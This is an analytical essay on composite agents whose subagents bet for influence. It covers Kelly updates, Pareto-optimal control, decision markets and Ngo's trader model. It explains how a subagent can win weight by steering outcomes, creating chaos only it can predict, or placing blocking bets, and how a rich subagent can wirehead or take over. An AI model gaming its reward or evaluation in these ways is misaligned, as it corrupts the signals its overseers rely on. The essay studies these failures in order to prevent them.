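# Subagents that win internal bets by steering the actions they bet on

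## How bets decide which subagent controls a composite agent

A composite agent's choices come from several subagents, each with its own beliefs and aims. The subagents might be two owners of one robot, the divisions of a company, or competing hypotheses and wishes within a single mind. In some models of rational agency, the subagents bet against each other on what will happen, and the winners gain weight, which is a subagent's share of influence over the composite agent's actions. If the bets use an internal currency, a subagent's weight is its share of the total wealth.

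When bets decide which subagents have control, it passes to those that predict well. But a subagent with some control can also win bets by causing the events it bet on. This is called steering, and it can let a subagent gain weight without knowing more than its rivals. The same problem arises when a firm or government lets betting prices pick its policies.

### Why subagents would agree to bet

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

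An even split gives each of them 20 for certain. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. The policy is in effect a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake, and before the cake arrives, both would choose it over the even split.

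A robot that gives its owners' interests fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and the split scores 20. The split wins when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot could break the tie by colour, but one owner's expected utility would never exceed 20.) The robot must therefore adjust the weights when it sees the colour. It starts both at one half and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to that colour. A red cake gives 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. Critch and Russell prove more generally that any policy that cannot be improved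 for one owner without making another worse off must shift weight towards the better predictor.

The agreement depends on two demanding conditions. First, Alice and Bob must each know what the other believes and still keep their own beliefs. If they came to share the same beliefs, the weights would never change, so fixed weights would be enough. Second, the loser must honour the deal, even though Bob, on seeing a red cake, has every reason to ask for half of it.

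Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, object to treating such agreements as improvements. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so a trade that rests on incompatible beliefs may only indicate that somebody is mistaken. Their criterion requires that everyone prefer a change and that some single belief would make it attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test, since Alice does better than 20 only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Whatever the true chance, together they can expect 30 from the bet, compared with 40 from the split. For a single cake, this objection seems to deserve real weight against the argument from consent. Over many rounds, the bets are also useful for sorting good predictors from bad ones.

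### The weight update

The rule that moved Alice's and Bob's weights is the one that results when bettors follow a well-known gambling strategy. Kelly betting means staking whatever share of one's wealth maximises its expected rate of compound growth, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Where a bettor can take either side of a bet at the same price, this amounts to spreading all of one's wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone in a prediction market bets this way. (A prediction market trades shares that pay 1 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise, so that the price of a share serves as a probability.)

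For example, two subagents, X and Y, bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. X has weight 0.6 and gives rain a probability of 30%. Y has weight 0.4 and gives it 80%. X puts 0.18 on rain and 0.42 on dry weather, while Y puts 0.32 on rain and 0.08 on dry weather. The pot totals 1, with 0.50 on each outcome, so the price of rain is 0.50, which is the average of the two probabilities weighted by wealth. If it rains, the subagents split the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on rain, so X receives 0.18/0.50 = 0.36 and Y receives 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

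| Subagent | Weight before | Probability of rain | Weight if it rains | Weight if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 30% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Y | 0.40 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.16 |

In general:

new weight = (old weight × probability given to what happened) ÷ (sum of the same product over all subagents)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A subagent's old weight serves as the prior probability that its forecast is the correct one, the probability it gave to the event is the likelihood, and its new weight is the posterior. With only two subagents, the denominator cancels, and the update multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the event. Y's odds against X began at 2 to 3. Rain multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.3, which gives 16 to 9, or weights of 0.64 for Y and 0.36 for X.

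The same arithmetic applies to a single reasoner who puts 60% trust in X's forecast and 40% in Y's, and so gives rain a probability of 0.50. After rain, the reasoner's trust shifts to 36% in X's forecast and 64% in Y's, so if both forecasts stay the same for the next day, the reasoner's probability of rain rises to 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.62. One can therefore picture a Bayesian mind as a group of bettors whose money is the mind's degrees of trust, which makes Kelly betting a natural choice for subagents.

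Kelly betting also makes it irrelevant where one draws the line around a subagent, because X and Y together bet against an outsider exactly as one bettor with wealth 1 and a belief of 50% would. This equivalence fails if each subagent stakes everything on the outcome it thinks likelier. X would then bet 0.6 on dry weather and Y 0.4 on rain, a net bet of 0.2 on dry weather, although their pooled belief favours neither outcome. All-or-nothing betting would also ruin X on the first wet day, whereas a Kelly bettor loses everything only if it gave no probability at all to what happened. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) pools beliefs with a weighted geometric average instead of the arithmetic one, and shows that with suitable beliefs, aims and weights every subagent can gain by joining the composite.

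Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated such a market with 100 Kelly bettors who had equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs scattered between 0 and 1. After an event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated around the bettors who believed its chance was about 2/3, and the distribution of wealth matched the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound on the market's log loss, where the log loss of a forecast is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what happened. Summed over all rounds, the log loss of the market price exceeds that of any bettor i by at most ln(1/w), where w is i's starting share of the total wealth. With 100 equal bettors, the excess over the best bettor is at most ln 100, about 4.6, however long the betting goes on. The bound holds because a bettor who beat the price by more than this would own more than the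 total wealth in the market, which is impossible.

The analogy with Bayes' rule can mislead. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work with Russell, that the shift in weights resembles Bayesian updating in its algebra but means something quite different. Ordinary updating makes a hypothesis that predicts well more credible, whereas a composite agent also gives more weight to the preferences of a subagent that predicts well. Alice gets more cake because she was right about the colour, even though that has no bearing on who ought to have cake.

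### What the update assumes

The update rewards knowledge only if the event that the subagents bet on does not depend on them. Rain meets this condition, and so does the colour of the cake if neither Alice nor Bob can change the icing. A gain in weight is then evidence of predictive merit, meaning accuracy that a subagent would also show if someone else chose the actions.

Without the assumption, the formula still holds, and so does the guarantee on log loss, which Beygelzimer and colleagues prove for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks. If a subagent can bring about what it predicted, the market price will come to follow that subagent's forecasts and will be accurate, but this no longer implies that the subagent knew more than the others. Critch and Russell do not treat this case, leaving for future work the situation in which the owners keep some active control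 over the machine once it is running.

Proper scoring rules rely on the same assumption. Such a rule scores forecasts so that honest reporting has the highest expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If Y believes the chance of rain is 80%, Y expects a score of −0.500 from reporting 80%, but −0.526 from reporting 70% and −0.545 from reporting 90%. Kelly betting applies this rule, because each round changes the logarithm of a subagent's weight by its logarithmic score minus that of the market price. (This gives a subagent a reason to be honest only if it ignores its own effect on the price, as Beygelzimer and colleagues assume.) *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit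 statement of the condition about outcomes to McCarthy in 1956, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event.

### Bets that choose actions

An agent choosing between actions needs to know what would follow from each one, but it will only see the result of the one it takes. It can deal with this by using conditional bets, which the parties cancel, with a full refund, unless a stated action is taken. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives an example with two traders, Joan and Henry, and an asset whose value tracks national welfare. Joan thinks the asset will be worth 140 if the government adopts a certain policy, and Henry thinks 100. Joan agrees to buy it from him for 130 on condition that the policy passes. If it passes and she is right, she gains 10. If the policy doesn't pass, Henry returns the 130 and neither of them gains or loses.

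A decision market is a set of conditional bets whose prices are used to choose an action. In an example from LessWrong, a company will open a shop in either Arcadia or Boston, and lets its employees trade shares in the future revenue of each. The Arcadia shares trade at about 80 and the Boston shares at about 120. The company therefore opens in Boston, pays out on the Boston shares and reverses every trade in Arcadia shares.

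The design in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) combines conditional markets with a decision rule, which turns forecasts or prices into a choice of action. The simplest rule picks the option with the best forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager choosing between two developers, who runs a market on each one's chance of finishing on time. Under the simplest rule, the manager hires the developer whose market has the higher price. A decision rule can also be random, for instance by making the better-rated option likely but not certain to be chosen.

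Futarchy applies this to government. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets determine which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly imply higher expected welfare with it than without it. In Joan's market, prices of 125 if the policy passes and 65 if it fails would be enough to pass it. Hanson's argument for trusting such prices relies on people who bet without relevant knowledge losing their money and dropping out, just as weight shifts away from subagents that bet badly.

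That sorting is sound as long as the bettors don't influence the outcomes they bet on. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual argument for honest forecasts assumes that the future is independent of the market. A decision market cannot meet this condition, because its prices select the action and the action affects the result. A composite agent is even further from meeting it, because its subagents' winnings are themselves influence over what happens next.

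## How control over actions turns into winning bets

Suppose a composite agent has two subagents, A and B, with starting weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Each round, the agent goes left or right, and both subagents are Kelly bettors who bet on which it will do. The ratio of A's weight to B's starts at 11 to 9. After each round, this ratio is multiplied by the probability A gave to the action the agent took, divided by the probability B gave to it.

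Although A understands the world no better than B does, it can gain weight by betting on what the agent will do, or by steering the agent towards results that only A can predict. It can also protect the weight it has by betting so heavily against an option that the agent never tries it.

### Bets on the agent's own actions

An own-action bet is a bet on what the composite agent itself will do. Suppose the heavier subagent decides where the agent goes, and A, with a weight of 0.55, wants to go left. A gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. The agent goes left, so A's odds triple from 11 to 9 to 11 to 3, and its weight rises to 0.79. A is still heavier, so it decides again and its odds triple again. After five rounds its odds are 297 to 1, a weight of 0.997.

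The starting weights alone determined who won. If B had started with a weight of 0.55, it would have sent the agent right. B gives that action a probability of 0.7 and A gives it 0.1, so B's odds would have grown sevenfold each round. A's forecasts are worse than B's when neither subagent controls the action. If a coin toss sends the agent left once and right once, A's odds triple and then shrink by a factor of seven, ending at 11 to 21, and its weight falls to 0.34. So A's success while it chose the actions is not evidence that it predicts well.

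B can see that A is in charge, so it could copy A's forecast instead of giving "left" only 0.3. The ratio between their probabilities would then be 1, and the weights would stay where they are. This limits own-action bets, but B may be unable to copy. In some theories, a forecast of an action is also a vote for it. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats a goal as a prediction held so firmly that the body acts to make it true. A subagent of this kind that wanted to go right could not adopt A's forecast without giving up its own aim.

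A can also hide its choice by tossing a coin in private each round and following the result. B can then do no better than give each direction 50%. A knows the direction and can stake everything on it, which doubles A's odds each round.

The less B expects an action, the more A gains by taking it. If B gives "left" a probability of only 1%, and A stakes everything on "left" and then goes left, A's odds grow a hundredfold. Its weight passes 0.99 in a single round. An ordinary prediction market has the same feature, since a share that costs one cent pays a dollar to anyone who can make the event happen. (Abram Demski, who writes on theories of rational agency, has proposed limits on the returns from such bets for this reason.)

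### Drawing the action from the forecasts

If the heavier subagent decides, A has full control with only 55% of the weight. Drawing the action at random from the weighted average of the two forecasts looks fairer. The chance of going left is then 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63. If the agent goes left, A's weight rises to 0.495/0.63, or about 0.786. If it goes right, A's weight falls to 0.055/0.37, or about 0.149. A's expected weight after the round is 0.63 × 0.786 + 0.37 × 0.149 = 0.55, the same as before.

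This holds for any forecasts. Let w be A's weight, a(x) the probability A gives to action x, and P(x) the weighted average forecast. If the agent takes action x, A's new weight is w × a(x)/P(x). Because the agent takes x with probability P(x), that term cancels:

expected new weight = sum over x of P(x) × w × a(x)/P(x) = w × (sum over x of a(x)) = w

A's probabilities sum to 1 whatever it reports, so A cannot raise its expected weight by changing its forecast, even to a more accurate one. Steering raises A's expected weight only if A can move the chance of an action away from the price at which the subagents bet. If A could raise the chance of "left" from 0.63 to 0.8 after the bets were placed, its expected weight would be about 0.66.

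A's expected weight stays at 0.55, but its actual weight moves up or down every round. By the martingale convergence theorem, a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 and whose expected change is always zero must eventually settle. As long as the two forecasts differ by some minimum amount, a weight strictly between 0 and 1 keeps jumping, so A's weight can only settle at 0 or 1. Since its expected weight is still 0.55, A ends up with all the weight with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45. If B's forecasts gradually came to match A's, the weights could settle somewhere in between.

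Drawing each action from the average forecast is equivalent to choosing a permanent controller by lottery, which also explains why one subagent takes over. Suppose a lottery before the first round picks A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, and the winner draws every action from its own forecast. The chance that the agent goes left twice in a row is then 0.55 × 0.9² + 0.45 × 0.3² = 0.486. Drawing from the average forecast gives the same chance, 0.63 × 0.771 = 0.486, where 0.771 is the new average after the first "left". The two procedures give the same probability to every sequence of actions, so the weights only track how clearly the agent's behaviour reveals which subagent was chosen. With these forecasts, the eventual winner's weight reaches 0.99 within ten rounds in more than nine runs out of ten.

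Whether this is a failure depends on the composite agent's purpose. The rule gives subagents no reason to steer, because none of them profits on average. But an agent that was supposed to act for both subagents will end up acting for one, and the winner's excellent prediction record won't be evidence of what it knows about the world.

### Results that only one subagent can predict

Now suppose the subagents bet only on what the agent observes after it has moved. If the agent goes left, it sees the top card of a deck, and the subagents bet on whether the card is red or black. If it goes right, it sees a clock that both subagents can predict perfectly. Before each round, A secretly picks a colour at random and puts a card of that colour on top of the deck. The heavier subagent again chooses the move, and A sends the agent left.

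A knows the colour and stakes everything on it, while B can only give each colour 50%, so A's odds double each round. A's weight is 0.71 after one round and about 0.975 after five, when its odds are 352 to 9. This is private predictability, meaning that only one subagent can predict the result of the chosen action. B loses even if it knows that the agent will go left every time. Copying A would help B only if B could see A's stake before placing its own.

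A may have only seen the top card, rather than arranged the deck. In that case it knows something that B doesn't, and would predict the card equally well if someone else sent the agent left, so some of its gain is earned. But A also controls how often it gets to use its knowledge. If a coin toss picked the direction, the agent would see a card in about half of the rounds, so A's odds would double half as often. If someone else always sent the agent right, A would gain nothing. This makes merit hard to separate from steering, because the same bets reward A both for knowing about cards and for making the agent look at them.

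A's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect either. If A names the right colour four times out of five and gives the colour it names a probability of 80%, four hits and a miss multiply its odds by 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. This raises its weight from 0.55 to 0.76.

A's gain depends on how much better it predicts than B. If A cared only about its own logarithmic score, it would have no preference between left and right, since it can predict both with certainty and would score zero, the best possible, either way. But weight is a share of a fixed total, so A gains nothing on the right, where B predicts equally well, and gains ln 2, about 0.69, on B every round on the left. Competition for weight therefore gives A a reason to lead the agent into situations that the other subagents predict badly, and even to create them. A would have the same incentive if every visit to the card table cost the agent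 money.

### Chaos and self-set rewards in Ngo's model

The independent researcher Richard Ngo has sketched a model of a rational agent whose subagents, which he calls traders, can bet and act. They earn money by predicting what the agent will observe and by taking actions that lead to reward. They spend it on their own computations, bids to control the agent's actions for some number of steps, and votes about which outcomes should bring reward. Ngo presents this as a messy toy model that draws mostly on other people's ideas.

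One reader objected that if a subagent can control actions and also profits from predicting observations, its best strategy is to create as much chaos as possible of a kind that only it can predict. Another reader suspected that a subagent could extract a lot of money and gain outsize control by taking an action and moving the market at the same time.

Another objection was that once a subagent became rich, it could vote to reward something it finds very easy to get, collect the reward, and spend it on keeping things that way. This is usually called wireheading, which means taking over one's own source of reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ngo's replies address this objection, but only some of them help against chaos.

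Ngo's main reply is that if a reward becomes easy to get, other subagents will notice and bid up the price of controlling the agent, which will remove the profit. To keep making money, the rich subagent would have to reward outcomes that only it can achieve, which he thinks is much harder. But a subagent creating private chaos already has an advantage its rivals can't match. They could still bid to keep the agent away from the deck. With only two subagents, B loses exactly what A gains, so B has as much reason to bid as A does. But if there are a hundred small rivals, each would bear about a hundredth of the loss and would have little reason to pay to stop it.

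Ngo also suggests that votes should have diminishing returns, so that spending a hundred times as much would not buy a hundred times the reward. He mentions quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number. This would make capturing the reward more expensive, but a subagent that profits from chaos doesn't need to win any votes.

Ngo adds that the other subagents would keep earning money from their predictions about what the agent observes. A rich subagent could try to cut off this income by making observations trivial to predict, such as by keeping the agent in a dark room, which he compares to depression. But most other subagents would assign that outcome a very low reward, so he thinks the strategy works only once one subagent already holds a large share of the wealth. Chaos does not have this weakness, because the rivals lose money with every prediction.

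The critic who raised the problem of easy rewards was not persuaded, arguing that a rich subagent does not need a task that only it can perform. It can pick one that every subagent can do perfectly and keep buying control indefinitely, because it already has most of the money. Ngo accepts that something like this can happen and does not think a model of rational agents should rule it out, since people do fall into cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. He asks instead how to set the model's parameters to make such takeovers as unlikely as possible.

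Ngo's argument from competition seems fairly strong when the subagents are about equally rich and the reward is available to all of them. It seems weak against private predictability, and weaker still once one subagent has most of the wealth. His remedy for the misuse of control, auctioning it, has to work in those harder cases too.

### Bets that keep an option from being tried

A subagent that already has enough weight may not need to win any more, only to keep the agent away from actions that would prove the subagent wrong. It can do this with a blocking bet, which is a conditional bet that makes an option look so bad that the agent never tries it. Because the option is never tried, the subagent gets its stake back. People on internet forums call this the futarchy exploit or the futarchy hack.

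*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can take either 5 or 10 dollars. Its utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so taking 10 dollars is better. The agent picks the option with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking that option. It gets these expectations from a logical inductor, a formal reasoner whose degrees of belief are the prices in a market where traders bet on logical and mathematical statements.

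One trader starts with most of the wealth. It uses conditional bets to hold the expected utility of taking 5 dollars at about 0.5, which is correct, and of taking 10 dollars at about 0, which is absurd. The agent takes the 5 dollars, so the trader's bets about the 5 dollars are accurate and its bets about the 10 dollars are void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round, and no other trader is rich enough to move the price. Garrabrant concludes that such an agent can settle permanently on the 5 dollars.

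The same thing can happen with A and B at their starting weights. Suppose left pays 5 dollars, right pays 10 dollars, and the agent chooses the direction with the higher estimated payoff. Both subagents estimate that left pays 5. B is certain that right pays 10, but A bets that it pays nothing. The weighted average for right is 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 = 4.50 dollars, which is less than 5, so the agent goes left. Because the market cancels the bets about right and both subagents were equally accurate about left, their weights stay at 0.55 and 0.45.

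Own-action bets and private predictability increase A's weight, whereas a blocking bet only preserves it:

| Rounds played | A's weight with own-action bets | A's weight with private predictability | A's weight with blocking bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.710 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.830 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.907 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.550 |
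| 5 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.550 |

If the agent went right even once, A would be ruined, because A gave no probability to what the agent would find there. If A had given the 10 dollars a 1% chance, the estimate for right would have been about 4.56 dollars, still low enough to keep the agent from going there, but one visit would have cut A's weight to about 0.012. A high market probability that the agent will go right doesn't hurt A unless the agent actually does, because the action itself settles the bet.

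The trader in Garrabrant's example starts with most of the wealth, but a trader can sometimes block an action with much less. Suppose that left is worth L, right is really worth R, and A bets that right is worth D. The agent avoids right when A's weight is greater than (R − L)/(R − D). If L is 5 dollars, R is 10 and D is 0, A needs more than half of the total weight. If L is 9 instead, A needs only a little more than a tenth, because the two options are nearly equal. If the market also accepts bets that going right will cost the agent 100 dollars, A can make the agent take 5 dollars instead of 10 with less than 5% of the weight.

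Because a blocking bet wins nothing, A needs some other reason to make one. It may want the agent to go left, or it may expect B to do better than A in bets about what lies on the right. A may also keep its stacked deck on the left. The blocking bet then sends the agent to the card table even though A no longer directly controls the direction, and the cards double A's odds. After one round, A's weight is 0.71 and the estimate for right has dropped from 4.50 to 2.90 dollars, which makes that option even harder to revive.

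A might also sincerely believe that going right would be a disaster. The prices and the agent's choice would be the same, and A would never find out that it was wrong. B's correct bet would earn nothing, because the market refunds all bets on options that the agent doesn't take. The price of such an option can therefore stay wrong even when no subagent is trying to manipulate it, so removing every motive for blocking bets wouldn't solve this problem.

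The 5-and-10 example was constructed as a worst case. It shows that such a market can exist, but not how often one would arise. It is also unusually easy to repair. Commenters on Garrabrant's post pointed out that an agent able to prove what each action pays need not be fooled, and that the problem disappears in this example if the market must give a probability of 1 to anything already proven. This is little help with decisions whose consequences can only be learned from experience, which include most practical decisions.

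Government by betting market is one example. A rich opponent of a policy can bet that it would do great harm. If the bet moves the price far enough, the policy never becomes law, and the opponent gets the money back and can bet it against the next proposal. Hanson relies on ignorant bettors going broke, but this opponent can stay rich because bettors can lose money only on policies that the government adopts.

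## The view that bets should cover the world and not the agent's own choices

In the own-action bet, A gained weight because each move to the left counted as a correct forecast by A and a wrong one by B. A natural response is that the agent's own action should never count as evidence for the subagent that predicted it, and that only what the agent observes after acting should change the weights.

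### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

Critch and Russell prove a theorem in which the weights already follow this rule. Their agent serves two or more principals, meaning the people or groups it acts for, over a fixed number of rounds. Before it starts, the principals agree on a policy, which settles how the agent will choose after every possible history. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. The theorem holds that a policy for two principals is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which it always chooses the action that maximises

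w₁ × P₁(o | Do(a)) × V₁ + w₂ × P₂(o | Do(a)) × V₂

Here a is the actions the agent has taken so far, and o is what it has observed. V₁ is the utility principal 1 expects, by its own beliefs, if the agent takes the action under consideration. P₁(o | Do(a)) is the probability principal 1 assigns to the observations, supposing that something outside the model set the actions. Each principal's current weight is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigns to the observations in this way.

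The Do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of a whole history is a product with one factor for each state of the world, observation and action. To get P(o | Do(a)), one deletes the factors for the actions and sums the result over all the states of the world that the agent cannot see. Critch describes the same quantity as the probability of the history under a policy that takes exactly those actions whatever happens.

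The proof turns the principals into a single uncertain agent. In the proof, a hidden coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂, picks one of the two principals at the start. The world then works as that principal believes, and that principal's wishes are the ones to satisfy. Since the principals could always choose between two policies by lottery, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for some such coin. An agent following that policy must use its observations to infer which principal the coin picked. Desai, Critch and Russell state in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) that the probability that the coin picked a given principal is proportional to that principal's starting weight times the probability that principal gave to the observations, given the actions.

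Under this rule, a subagent can't gain weight by betting on the agent's own action. Counting the action tripled A's odds each round. Under Do(left), the action contributes a factor of 1 to both subagents, so the odds stay at 11 to 9 however many rounds are played. Suppose the agent also sees a green light on the left, to which A gave a probability of 0.6 and B gave 0.4. This multiplies the odds by 1.5, making them 11 to 6 and raising A's weight to 0.65. Counting the action as well would have multiplied the odds by 4.5 and raised A's weight to 0.85.

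A subagent can disguise a bet on the agent's own action as a bet about the world. If there is a card on the left and a clock on the right, A could bet that the agent will see a card. The rule prevents this too, because both subagents are certain that the agent will see a card if it moves left. But a market that follows the rule must make every bet conditional on the agent's actions, including bets about later rounds.

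The theorem gives the rule less support than it appears to. In Critch and Russell's model, all the principals know the policy, so they agree on how likely each action is, and the action factors would cancel from the odds even if they were left in. No subagent in the model can therefore win by predicting the agent's choice better than its rivals. In a composite agent, A and B can disagree about what the agent will do, and ignoring that disagreement is a design decision that needs its own argument.

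### Why an agent's choices tell it nothing new

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes such an argument about a single model that learns to predict an expert's behaviour and then acts on its own predictions. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. A model trained on the expert's behaviour learns, correctly, that whoever opens box 1 finds a prize in it.

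The model now has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule raises its probability that the prize is in box 1 to one, although the correct probability is still one half. Had it picked box 2, it would have made the same mistake about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. It arises because the prize's location influenced the expert's choices in the training data but not the model's own choice. If the model conditions on Do(box 1) instead of "box 1", its probability for each box stays at one half until it opens the box.

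Their second example has five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The model assigns probability 0.6 to an expert choosing the best machine and 0.1 to an expert choosing each of the others. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, that choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is better than machine 1 by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double even though machine 3 lost.

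Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, in which machine 1 was the best. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs, and in one of these it played machine 3 in nineteen rounds and won five times. When the model learned only from the payouts, it tried several machines in every run and played machine 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. Six runs are too few to measure how reliable each method is, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

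An earlier experiment, in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), is closer to the own-action bet. Its agent combined two systems, each designed for a different environment. The first chose action 0 with probability 0.9 and expected to observe 0 with probability 0.6. The second chose and expected 1 with the same probabilities. The agent started with equal weights on the two systems and, for each action, used the weights to pick at random which system would choose. Some runs ended with full weight on the wrong system when both actions and observations changed the weights, but the agent always converged on the right one when only observations did.

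The correction makes learning slower. In this experiment, an action multiplies the odds by 9, so three matching actions take them from even to beyond 99 to 1. An observation multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.5 and favours the right system 60% of the time, so reaching 99 to 1 takes about 57 rounds on average. The first method's speed was worthless, though, because most of the movement in the odds came from the agent's own random choices.

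Philosophers also object that the prices of own-action bets are not really forecasts. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs an argument by Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose A controls the agent and values going right at 5 more than going left. If a bet on "left" costs 94 and pays 100, A should take it and go left, for a net gain of 6 on the bet. A bet that costs 2 and pays 8 is equally attractive because it has the same net gain. But A should refuse one that costs 1 and pays 5, although its odds are better than those of the other two. A's decision depends on whether the net gain exceeds 5, so its willingness to bet reveals no probability.

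Spohn and Isaac Levi use arguments of this kind to claim that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. Rabinowicz disputes that conclusion, as does *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which answers the main arguments for it and proposes several uses for such probabilities. Levi replies to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that he and Spohn consider these probabilities useless for deliberation, but not incoherent in themselves. A composite agent does not have to settle this dispute. It may need forecasts of its own later choices to plan, and it can use them without letting any subagent gain weight from them.

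### Which acts the rule must cover

The Do rule works only if one knows which events are the agent's actions and what influenced them. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box determined where the prize was, opening box 1 really would make it certain that the prize was there. The same observed frequencies can fit either causal story, and the two stories require different updates. (Where the model can see everything the expert saw, the two kinds of update agree and self-delusion does not arise.)

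In a composite agent, the subagent that chooses the action may also know more than its rivals. Suppose A has looked inside the boxes and then opens box 1. B should infer that the prize is there. But if B must forecast as though something external had set the action, it has to assign the prize a 50% probability, and it loses weight to A when the prize appears. It seems better not to score subagents on how well they predict the action, but still to let B use it as evidence. But A could exploit this by opening the box with the frog and betting against the prize that B expects.

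Private predictability is a more serious problem. When A secretly stacks the deck and sends the agent to look at it, the card counts as an observation, so A's correct forecast earns weight under the Do rule. If the accounts listed A's stacking of the deck as an action, B's forecast would become P(red | Do(left), Do(A puts red on top)), which is 1, and the odds would not move. The rule could therefore handle private predictability in principle, but it would require a complete record of everything the subagents do, and A profits because B has no such record.

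Critch lists a related limitation of the theorem, that it assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment. Subagents that can rearrange the environment out of sight are on both sides of that boundary.

### The incentive to seek disagreement

Even when nobody stacks a deck, the Do rule rewards subagents for steering the agent towards questions on which they disagree. Suppose the agent has taken an action and the subagents forecast what it will see. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that A and B give to seeing x. If x occurs, the logarithm of A's odds against B changes by ln(a(x)/b(x)). Since A believes that x will occur with probability a(x), the change it expects is

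expected gain in log odds = sum over x of a(x) × ln(a(x)/b(x))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of A's forecast from B's, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the forecasts are identical and positive otherwise, so A expects to gain from any disagreement.

If A gives a red card a probability of 0.95 and B gives it 0.5, A expects to gain 0.95 × ln 1.9 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 = 0.610 − 0.115, or about 0.49 nats a round. A gain of one nat, the unit of natural logarithms, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Five rounds at this rate would raise A's weight from 0.55 to about 0.94.

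B expects to gain from the same card. By its own beliefs, its log odds against A will rise by 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), which is about 0.83 nats. So two subagents that care only about influence may both want the agent to look at the card, whatever that costs the agent. In the following example, their preferences are the reverse of what would be best for it:

| Action | Payoff to the agent | A's probability of the event | B's probability of the event | Gain A expects (nats) | Gain B expects (nats) |
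|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 dollars | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight on | 5 dollars | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Left | 0 dollars | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

They can't both be right about what they will gain. If the card is actually red half the time, A loses 0.83 nats a round on the left. A breaks even when the card is red about 78% of the time and gains only above that. An overconfident subagent that keeps choosing left therefore loses the weight that let it choose. This protects against subagents that only think they know more, but not against one that arranges the result, since A with its stacked deck gains every round at no risk.

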